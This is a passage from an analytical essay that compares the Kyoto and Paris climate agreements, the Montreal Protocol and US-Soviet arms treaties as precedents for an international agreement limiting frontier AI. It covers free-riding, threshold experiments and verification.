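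The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each country write its own pledge. Countries must submit a stronger pledge every few years, but have no legal duty to achieve it. According to Harvard International Review, Kyoto's strict, jointly negotiated targets probably kept some countries out, and the freedom to choose a target brought them into Paris, which has more than 190 parties. But that freedom lets governments promise little. They may also hesitate to criticise each other's failures, because that would draw attention to their own.

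Even these terms didn't keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. It left under Trump, returned under Biden, and left again under Trump. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the United States gave notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Particle.news' *U.S. Formally Exits Paris Climate Agreement for Second Time* lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside the agreement. The United States has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that lawyers dispute whether a president can do this alone.

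In November 2026 the United States stayed away from the annual climate conference for the second year in a row. In *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, Volcovici (2026) reported from Antalya that Democratic lawmakers and governors went anyway and promised that their country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, the conference ended with few meaningful commitments.

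### Signed, kept, effective

Kyoto did badly on signature, because a necessary party refused to join, but surprisingly well on compliance. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen checked the final accounts in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016) and found that all 36 countries that took part to the end had complied. Nine of them emitted more than their limit and made up the difference with credits, which the treaty allowed. This finding conflicts with the statement in Tech Policy Press' *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change* that many countries missed their targets.

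Shishlov and colleagues attribute most of the group's overachievement to the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990, which had put those countries' emissions far below their limits before Kyoto existed. Some of the other cuts were real but partly moved emissions to other countries. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012) that the protocol lowered domestic emissions in the committed countries by about 7% but didn't lower their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import. So although Kyoto's remaining members complied with the treaty, it did little to limit climate change.

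The best current evidence on Paris is the yearly Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The latest, from October 2026, puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines the different greenhouse gases. That is slightly below 2024, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, adds that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

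The pledges are also too small. About two thirds of countries have submitted new ones. If those countries fully met them, global emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15% below the 2025 level, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut by then, and even on that path warming would temporarily exceed 1.5°C, the stricter of the two Paris goals.

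Many countries are not on course to meet even their own Paris pledges. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) says that those on course have typically set targets so weak that current trends are enough to beat them. Counting fulfilled pledges would therefore make Paris look better than it is.

Still, expected warming has fallen considerably. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives UNEP's present estimates as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges. Changes in method also affect these estimates. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put warming at 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, about 0.3°C lower than the year before. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that improvement to a change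 in method and expected America's exit from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C.

Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9% higher, at roughly 64 billion tonnes.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy. But UNEP also notes in its 2026 summary that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. An opinion column, Deccan Herald's *The real failure on climate didn't happen in Brazil*, goes further and argues that the move away from fossil fuels is succeeding regardless of what countries say at the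 summits.

The effects of the treaties are hard to separate from those of cheaper technology. Chinese factories did much to make solar panels cheap, and no treaty obliged China to build them. Yet those factories grew by selling to Europe, where governments with Kyoto targets were subsidising solar power. Paris probably deserves some of the credit for the fall in expected warming, and cheaper technology probably deserves more, but nobody can reliably say how much each contributed. It is therefore too simple to say that climate diplomacy failed, though the treaties haven't produced cuts anywhere near the size that governments themselves said were necessary.

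### Why countries held back

The usual explanation is free-riding. A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost, but every country benefits, including those that did nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good.

Suppose every country is the same size. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings the world benefits of 24, shared equally among all countries.

| Number of countries | Own share of the benefit from one's own cut | Net result of cutting alone | Each country's net result if all cut | Result of doing nothing while all others cut |
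|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | +2 | +14 | +12 |
| 20 | 1.2 | −8.8 | +14 | +22.8 |
| 190 | 0.13 | −9.87 | +14 | +23.87 |

In every row, each country gains 14 if they all cut. With two countries, each gains by cutting whether or not the other does, so they hardly need a treaty. With 20, a country that cuts alone loses 8.8, and if all the others cut, it does better not to. Going from 20 countries to 190 changes little, because at 20 a free-rider already avoids the whole cost and keeps nearly all the benefit.

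The members of the G20 group of large economies, excluding the African Union, produce 76% of global emissions. An agreement among some twenty governments could in principle have delivered most of the needed cuts, but those governments haven't managed that either. So the number of countries doesn't fully explain why climate cooperation has fallen short.

The UN's procedure made things worse. Its climate talks work by consensus, according to CORE Econ's *Climate justice*. This gives a veto even to countries whose participation isn't necessary. Oil exporters can block any word of a final text, as Deccan Herald points out, even though an agreement among the big consumers of oil could succeed without their consent.

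The delay before benefits arrive could defeat cooperation even if free-riding disappeared. If the benefit of 24 arrives after 30 years and governments discount future benefits by 3% a year, it is worth 24 / 1.03^30, or about 9.9, today. That is less than the cost of 10, so even a single world government that counted this way would refuse to act. Elected politicians, who may be out of office in four years, have reason to discount more steeply. Shah (2026), in *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*, quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote UNEP's 2026 report, as saying of the outcome, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions".

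Kyoto and Paris also gave outsiders little reason to join. Neither had anything like the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. A country could leave Paris with a year's written notice.

### Experiments with a shared danger

Fear of a catastrophe that would hit every country might make countries cooperate, but the public-goods example leaves it out. Two laboratory experiments tested how much such fear affects cooperation.

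In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the group collected €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it collected less, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group, and they knew from the start which chance applied to them.

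Each student's fair share of the target was €20, which left €20 to take home. If nobody in a group paid, each student would take home an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Of the ten groups at each level, five reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%. The low-risk groups had little reason to pay, but half of the high-risk groups also failed, even though they had a strong reason to pay and could see what the others were paying. On average, those high-risk groups that failed came close to the target.

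In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know where the danger begins. In groups of ten, each player could contribute up to 20 chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every player. If the group's total stayed below a threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges of what they would give.

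Groups that knew the threshold mostly avoided the loss, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know the threshold. Their players still proposed ambitious targets for the group, then gave far too little to reach them. Governments have done roughly the same since Paris.

If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players are giving 135 chips between them, the tenth player's 15 chips decide whether everyone loses €15. Those chips cost that player only €6, so even a selfish player would give them. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player who gives it gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. Few people will spend €1 to get €0.20, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group of ten.

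Better science would help only if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds a lot. On these numbers, an expensive chip pays for itself only when that range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths in a follow-up published in 2014, and cooperation recovered when the range was narrow enough.

This problem is severe for AI because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous, or whether there is a single point at which that happens. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets an exact legal limit of 10^24 FLOP, but a training run slightly above it wouldn't cause a disaster. Countries would therefore lack the fear of disaster that kept the students below the known threshold, and inspectors and penalties would have to make them comply.

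The experiments are less discouraging for an agreement between two countries. If two players each stood in for five of Barrett and Dannenberg's original ten, with five times as much to lose, a chip would be worth 5 × €0.20, or €1, to the player who gave it, which is exactly its price. Uncertainty about the threshold discourages cooperation largely by making each player's effort seem pointless, and effort seems less pointless when there are only two players. The players in the experiments also had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge, so their situation was closer to the Paris Agreement than to a treaty with inspections.

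### What carries over to AI

The number of parties is the feature of the climate treaties that applies least to AI. An agreement on frontier AI needs the United States and China at first, not a conference where nearly 200 governments can each object to the wording. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a career climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of frontier laboratories and suggests that AI might be more tractable for this reason. But the essay also predicts that one or two dozen states will matter, and the table above shows that free-riding is already strong in groups of that size.

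Fossil fuels also have no chokepoint comparable to advanced chips. Many countries can mine coal, and none of them could stop the others from burning it.

The climate record provides little evidence about inspections. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions reasonably well from its fuel use, and the UN Environment Programme can publish which countries have cut their emissions, so countries' failures to meet their targets have mostly been public. This suggests that verification alone may not be enough, because governments can see others failing and do nothing. But it isn't evidence that rivals would ignore cheating on a treaty that protected their security, because they would have much stronger reasons to respond.

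Delay is harder to judge. If AI could cause serious harm within three years, the benefit of 24 from the earlier example would be worth about 22 today instead of 9.9, and acting would be an easy choice. This helps only if governments believe the harm is coming. The Milinski experiment suggests that perceived risk matters a great deal, since students who thought disaster unlikely didn't come near the target. On climate, governments have had a scientific consensus. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that AI safety advocates are still trying to build one and may not have time.

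Climate disasters give little reason to expect that a frightening AI accident would change governments' minds. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Pakistan floods of 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which led to action in proportion to the problem. The essay borrows an explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas all at once. According to the essay, AI governance has the ideas but no broad movement yet. The climate record counts against Chatham House's hope that a crisis could break the deadlock, and against act65's belief that climate cooperation gets easier as the damage accumulates. An AI accident might differ from a flood, though, in having a culprit and a specific system to switch off.

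The evidence of American unreliability applies almost completely to AI. The United States negotiated Kyoto and never ratified it, then joined Paris twice and left twice. It did so mostly because of its domestic politics, which would be the same for an AI treaty. China would have to ask whether an agreement could outlast the president who signed it. The four-month notice period that Finke proposes wouldn't keep America in the treaty, but it would at least give China early warning of a withdrawal.

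AI looks harder to cooperate on than climate in several ways. One country's emissions don't give it power over another, whereas a state that holds back on AI may fear falling permanently behind a rival. act65 adds that climate policy involves many small decisions over decades, most of them reversible, while a race to AGI might be settled in a single round if the winner can control what it builds.

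Restraint on AI would also mean giving up more than restraint on emissions. *Notes from the other existential risk* remarks, "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer." A country that closes a coal plant can get the same electricity from solar panels, but a more capable AI system has no such substitute. Technical progress has steadily made it cheaper to comply with a climate treaty, whereas better algorithms would make it more costly to comply with an AI treaty.

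### What climate campaigners say about China

Not everyone who has worked on climate sees that experience as simply a record of failure. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that the movement was "(mostly) wrong about China". For years China refused binding targets, and it contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen summit in 2009, so many campaigners dismissed it as an obstacle. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The essay argues that people make the same mistake when they claim China would never cooperate on AI.

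China's conduct did change a great deal, and forecasters in 2009 who treated its refusal as permanent were wrong. But this is weaker evidence for cooperation on AI than it seems, because China had good reasons to build solar panels without any treaty: they are a profitable export and reduce its dependence on imported fuel. It remains the largest emitter by far. Breakthrough Journal's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China* argues that its leaders still put growth ahead of rapid decarbonisation and have no intention of pursuing the 1.5°C goal. China has done most where helping the climate also helped its economy. A limit on frontier AI would require China to slow down an industry it wants to lead, so its record on coal is probably a better guide to how it would respond than its record on solar panels.

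## Ozone: the Montreal Protocol

People who reject the pessimistic lesson of climate diplomacy often point to the Montreal Protocol. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere. Every country has since ratified it. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, many regard it as the most successful environmental treaty ever. Few people dispute its success, but there is disagreement about whether the causes of that success would also be present in an AI agreement.

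### How governments came to agree

The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Other scientists had recently linked ozone loss to skin cancer, so the danger was easy to picture. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans, who used nearly half of the world's CFCs, soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most sprays.

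Most European governments refused to follow. They thought the science was too speculative to justify the cost, and British officials listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. American industry resisted too, and a senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". The US government also became less enthusiastic, and in 1982 some American negotiators said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known then what they knew now. When the United States began pressing for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries only to copy its existing ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The talks stalled again.

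In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. In 1986 DuPont, which had made progress on substitutes, came out in favour of an international limit. The Reagan administration was still divided, but a study by the president's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The United States then asked for a 95% cut, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze from 1992 on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

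### What the protocol requires

The protocol limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that closes its own factories therefore can't make up the difference by importing. Governments report their figures every year.

Poorer countries got easier terms. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of the world's CFCs. The original text let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990 the rich countries also agreed to pay the extra costs of switching, through a Multilateral Fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that a meeting in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to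 2029, including $360 million in new money.

The protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It also restricts imports of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

The treaty is unusually easy to tighten. If it already covers a chemical, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out, and the new timetable binds even the countries that voted against it. Countries have to ratify again only when a new chemical is added. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. UN climate talks have no such rule. In 1990 the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

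In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat reports in *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) that almost all parties have met their first targets for HFCs, and that world HFC production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

### Phase-out and recovery

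Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO reports that the amount of these substances high above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

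A single year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of polar winds kept the air cold. At its largest it covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, a scientist who works on NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

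The treaty also has a loophole for CFCs and similar chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products. Negotiators exempted these chemicals because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that these leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

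Montreal therefore does well on all three levels of success, though some of the early cuts would probably have happened without it. Sunstein notes that many countries reduced CFCs before the protocol took effect and went further than it required. But Europe had wanted only a freeze, and the poorer countries wanted payment before they would cut at all, so separate national decisions seem unlikely to have ended nearly all use.

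### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein thinks the treaty succeeded mainly because it was a bargain for the United States. The Montreal figures below are EPA estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein takes them from Scott Barrett, the economist who later co-designed the threshold experiment. The Kyoto figures come from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

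| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | $0.04 |

The studies used different methods, so the last column is a better guide than the totals. Most of the Montreal benefit came from avoided deaths. The EPA expected skin cancer caused by ozone loss to kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and estimated that a 50% cut in CFCs would reduce that number to 200,000.

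Many of those deaths were more than a century away, so governments can act on distant harm, at least when acting is cheap. The delay before the harm occurs therefore can't alone explain why they did so little about climate change.

Acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA projected that without any controls, 15.7% of the ozone layer would be gone by 2050 and 50% by 2100. If only the United States acted, the losses would be 10.4% and 49%. With the treaty, they would be 1.9% and 1.2%. So the United States had good reason to act even without other countries, but a much stronger reason to bring them in. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, since key countries gained by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals regardless of what the others did.

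Daniel Magraw's *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, a reply to Sunstein, criticises cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and suggests that governments also act for other reasons. The EPA's totals depend on debatable choices, including a low discount rate, which gives more weight to deaths far in the future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States, acting alone, would still have gained more than $6 for every dollar it spent.

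Magraw's second point is stronger. The United States had backed international controls four years before the advisers' study, while the British government resisted them for years even though its people also get skin cancer. ICI's exports explain that resistance much better than a national balance of costs and benefits does.

### Few producers, and something else to sell

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a small number of other companies made most of the rest, so regulators had few factories to deal with. But governments also felt pressure to please these few powerful companies, and in Britain that pressure worked against a treaty for a decade.

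The industry was about as concentrated in 1976 as in 1986, so concentration can't explain why DuPont changed its mind. The prospect of selling a replacement explains it better. Controls at home had left American companies with less to lose and more reason to look for alternatives. Once DuPont expected to have substitutes to sell, it wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty, so that rivals couldn't go on making CFCs outside it. ICI later saw the same commercial opportunity, and by 1990 the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. Companies developed the substitutes partly in response to regulation.

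DuPont's change of position also came soon after the discovery of the ozone hole, so we can't tell from timing alone which mattered more. Comparing different uses of the chemicals gives better evidence. In 1978 the United States quickly banned CFCs in sprays, for which manufacturers had cheap alternatives, but didn't ban them in refrigerators.

Something similar happened later with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. The protocol required rich countries to end most uses by 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said that nothing else worked as well. The United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its former use, and smaller ones for about another decade. It had led the campaign against CFCs, but it asked for delay under the same treaty when the substitutes were poor.

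The phase-out of halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, shows that a perfect substitute isn't always necessary. Rich countries stopped producing halons in 1994, before they stopped producing CFCs, although nothing else worked as well on some kinds of fire. Users recycled halons from old equipment and changed how they protected buildings. But they still had acceptable ways to put out fires.

### How trade limits could turn refusal into joining

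Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on enforcement and on the danger that production would move to countries outside the treaty. The trade measures addressed both problems and could also make countries want to join.

Suppose each of 21 identical countries gains 1 from trade with each of the others. Joining the treaty means giving up CFCs, which costs 6, and members stop trading with non-members. This example leaves out the environmental benefit, since a country gets almost all of it whether or not it joins.

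| Other countries already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 + 15 = 21 | Stay out |
| 13 | 13 | 6 + 7 = 13 | Either |
| 14 | 14 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Join |
| 20 | 20 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Join |

Countries inside the treaty cannot trade with countries outside it. Once 14 countries have joined, each of the others does better to join, and every new member increases the trade a country loses by staying out. With only five members, the same rule makes those five want to leave, because it cuts off their trade with most of the world.

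The difficulty is reaching the tipping point. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so a large group backed its trade limits from the start. Countries that gained from acting alone, as the United States did, could make up much of that group. The fund also helped by lowering the tipping point. In the example, if the fund pays 4 of the 6 that joining costs, the tipping point falls from 14 countries to 12.

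The history fits this account but doesn't prove it. South Korea had been expanding its own CFC production but joined in 1992. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) attributes this decision partly to fear of losing Western markets. Taiwan could not join because most governments don't recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to the fund, so the trade limits may not have been enough to persuade them.

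An AI agreement could use the same method on most countries. If the United States and China both signed, and refused to sell advanced chips or access to their best models to countries outside the agreement, few other states could build a frontier model of their own. Taiwan's example is also encouraging, because it would be awkward for Taiwan to sign an AI treaty.

The method is much less useful for getting China to sign. China is one of the two necessary parties, so it would not be joining a large group of existing members. The United States also already withholds its best chips from China, so it has partly used up this threat. It might have to offer to lift those controls instead.

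### The CFC-11 test

Governments report their own production under the protocol, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. For example, the atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, once a common ingredient of insulating foam, and sunlight high up destroys about 2% of that, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the amount in the air falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, about 50,000 tonnes must have been released. Some of that comes from old foam and refrigerators, which leak for decades.

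In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old equipment was unlikely to explain the rise, so the team suspected that someone was making the gas again.

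In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They combined models of how the wind had carried the air with measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which had recorded spikes of CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and penalties. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 average.

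Verification succeeded here without anyone needing permission to enter a Chinese factory, but scientists took more than five years to expose the cheating. In the earlier model of punishment between two rivals, with one-year periods, a delay that long is close to the point at which cheating becomes worthwhile. Five years would be far too slow for an AI inspector, because the whole American lead is about seven months. The culprits were also private companies whose government had little reason to protect them, whereas a secret military project would have its government's help.

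Finding the source of the CFC-11 emissions depended on having monitoring stations downwind, and much of the world has none. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), a company-led paper on cooling the planet with reflective particles, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for cooperation built on shared measurements. It also proposes putting chemical markers in the particles so that scientists can identify the maker after the wind has mixed them. CFC-11 has no such marker, which is partly why finding the source took longer than noticing the problem.

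Governments haven't fixed this weakness. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Measured levels of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, still don't match what countries report. The existing monitoring network is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

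AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where everyone's emissions mix and anyone can take a sample. Large training runs have outward signs, but these don't add up to a global total that inspectors could compare with what governments declare.

### Was ozone just an easy problem?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Dlal (2024) praised the treaty on its 37th anniversary as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One commenter called ozone "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because the industry was concentrated, there were very few factories and substitution was simple. The commenter thought it a misleading reference class for AI. Another replied that ozone still required a joint decision, and that AI is also concentrated, with only a handful of frontier laboratories, all in one country. This second commenter thought companies could therefore largely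 pause for at least a little while without much difficulty.

An ozone agreement looks easier in hindsight than it did to the negotiators, who made almost no progress for a decade. Yet the first commenter's reasons are sound, and a forecaster could have checked them in advance. The answer about concentration addresses only part of the objection, because it leaves out substitutes. On concentration, AI may even be more favorable to cooperation, since many countries could make CFCs and very few companies can make advanced chips.

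A substitute for a frontier model would have to do the same job at a similar price without the danger, and preferably earn its developer a profit. Existing models are one candidate, since companies could keep selling them under a limit on new training runs, and they may be good enough for a lot of office work. But a refrigerator only has to keep food cold, whereas companies and armies want a model that is better than their rivals'. A limit that applied to everyone would ease the pressure to compete, though it would still delay any medical and scientific advances the next models might bring. Specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could supply some of those advances without general abilities.

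The closest match to DuPont's new chemicals would be a safer kind of general AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. If a leading company expected to sell such a system before its rivals, it might lobby for limits on more dangerous kinds. Nobody has shown that such a system can compete with ordinary frontier models. Inspectors would also have to tell safer systems from more dangerous ones, which is much harder than telling an HFC from a CFC in a laboratory.

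Concentration without a substitute could still be enough for a short pause, as the second commenter suggested, because two governments could enforce a limit if they wanted one. AI also has one advantage over ozone: the company heads who called for a slowdown in September had no replacement to sell, while DuPont backed an international limit only after it had made progress on a substitute. But a longer limit would require companies to give up revenue year after year, and governments to give up military advantages that no substitute is likely to replace. For a limit of that kind, the American exemptions for methyl bromide are a better guide than the quick ban on spray cans.

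## Arms limits between Washington and Moscow

Unlike the ozone treaty, the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited military power. Both countries accepted these limits while keeping thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against each other. Between 1963 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed treaties on how they could test those weapons, how many missiles they could keep and how far they could defend themselves against attack.

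The arms limits between Washington and Moscow give optimists about AI cooperation, such as Greminger, a good argument. The two governments armed each other's enemies and planned for war with each other, yet they restricted the weapons they valued most, so distrust alone can't rule out a deal between Washington and Beijing. The number of parties also fits, because the arms limits needed only two governments. Both sides were also restraining themselves in a contest for military advantage, which is closer to the AI case than sharing the cost of clean air.

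### Three inspections or seven

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1958. Seismographs could detect underground explosions, but scientists couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. In recollections published by the diplomatic oral history archive ADST (2016), an American participant said Washington would not accept any plan without on-site inspection.

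Moscow saw the inspections as a cover for spying. According to a chronology in Time, in August 1960 the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 they withdrew that offer, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets were again talking about two or three.

Mark Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The Kennedy administration was divided over how many inspections it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

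To see how much the gap mattered, suppose seismographs record 50 ambiguous shocks a year in the Soviet Union and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of five hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would visit the most suspicious shocks first. Still, neither three nor seven visits would reliably catch a single test, though seven would be about twice as good as three against a series of tests. So the right number depended on how much harm one secret test could do, which seismologists couldn't determine.

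The two sides got past their deadlock over inspections by narrowing the ban. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but dropped his demand for a ban on all tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. After 12 days of negotiation, the two sides and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tests in the open air spread radioactive debris that other countries could detect from outside, much as scientists later traced CFC-11.

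None of the three governments has tested in the atmosphere since, so the treaty largely ended the fallout from their tests. But it did little to slow the arms race. The two superpowers moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The United States and China could take the same shortcut with AI by limiting only what satellites can see, such as the construction of very large data centres, without restricting how companies use the chips they already have. Such an agreement would be far easier to sign. But companies would then put more effort into improving algorithms and getting more out of existing chips, and the resulting progress, unlike underground tests, could be as dangerous as what the treaty banned.

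### From SALT to New START

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up an emergency hotline in June 1963 but did not sign their first limits on missiles until almost nine years later. That gap is a reason for caution about seeing the AI incident channel of 2026 as a first step. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that such channels are easy to agree on because each side benefits from avoiding an accidental war, whatever the other does.

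Soviet leaders at first rejected limits on missile defences. American officials thought such defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to make sure some got through. When the American defence secretary explained this in 1967, the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, pounded the table and replied that defence was moral, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. His government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty five years later.

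| Agreement | Main limit on each side | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Their own instruments | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors against long-range missiles, later 100 | Satellites and other intelligence | The United States left in 2002 |
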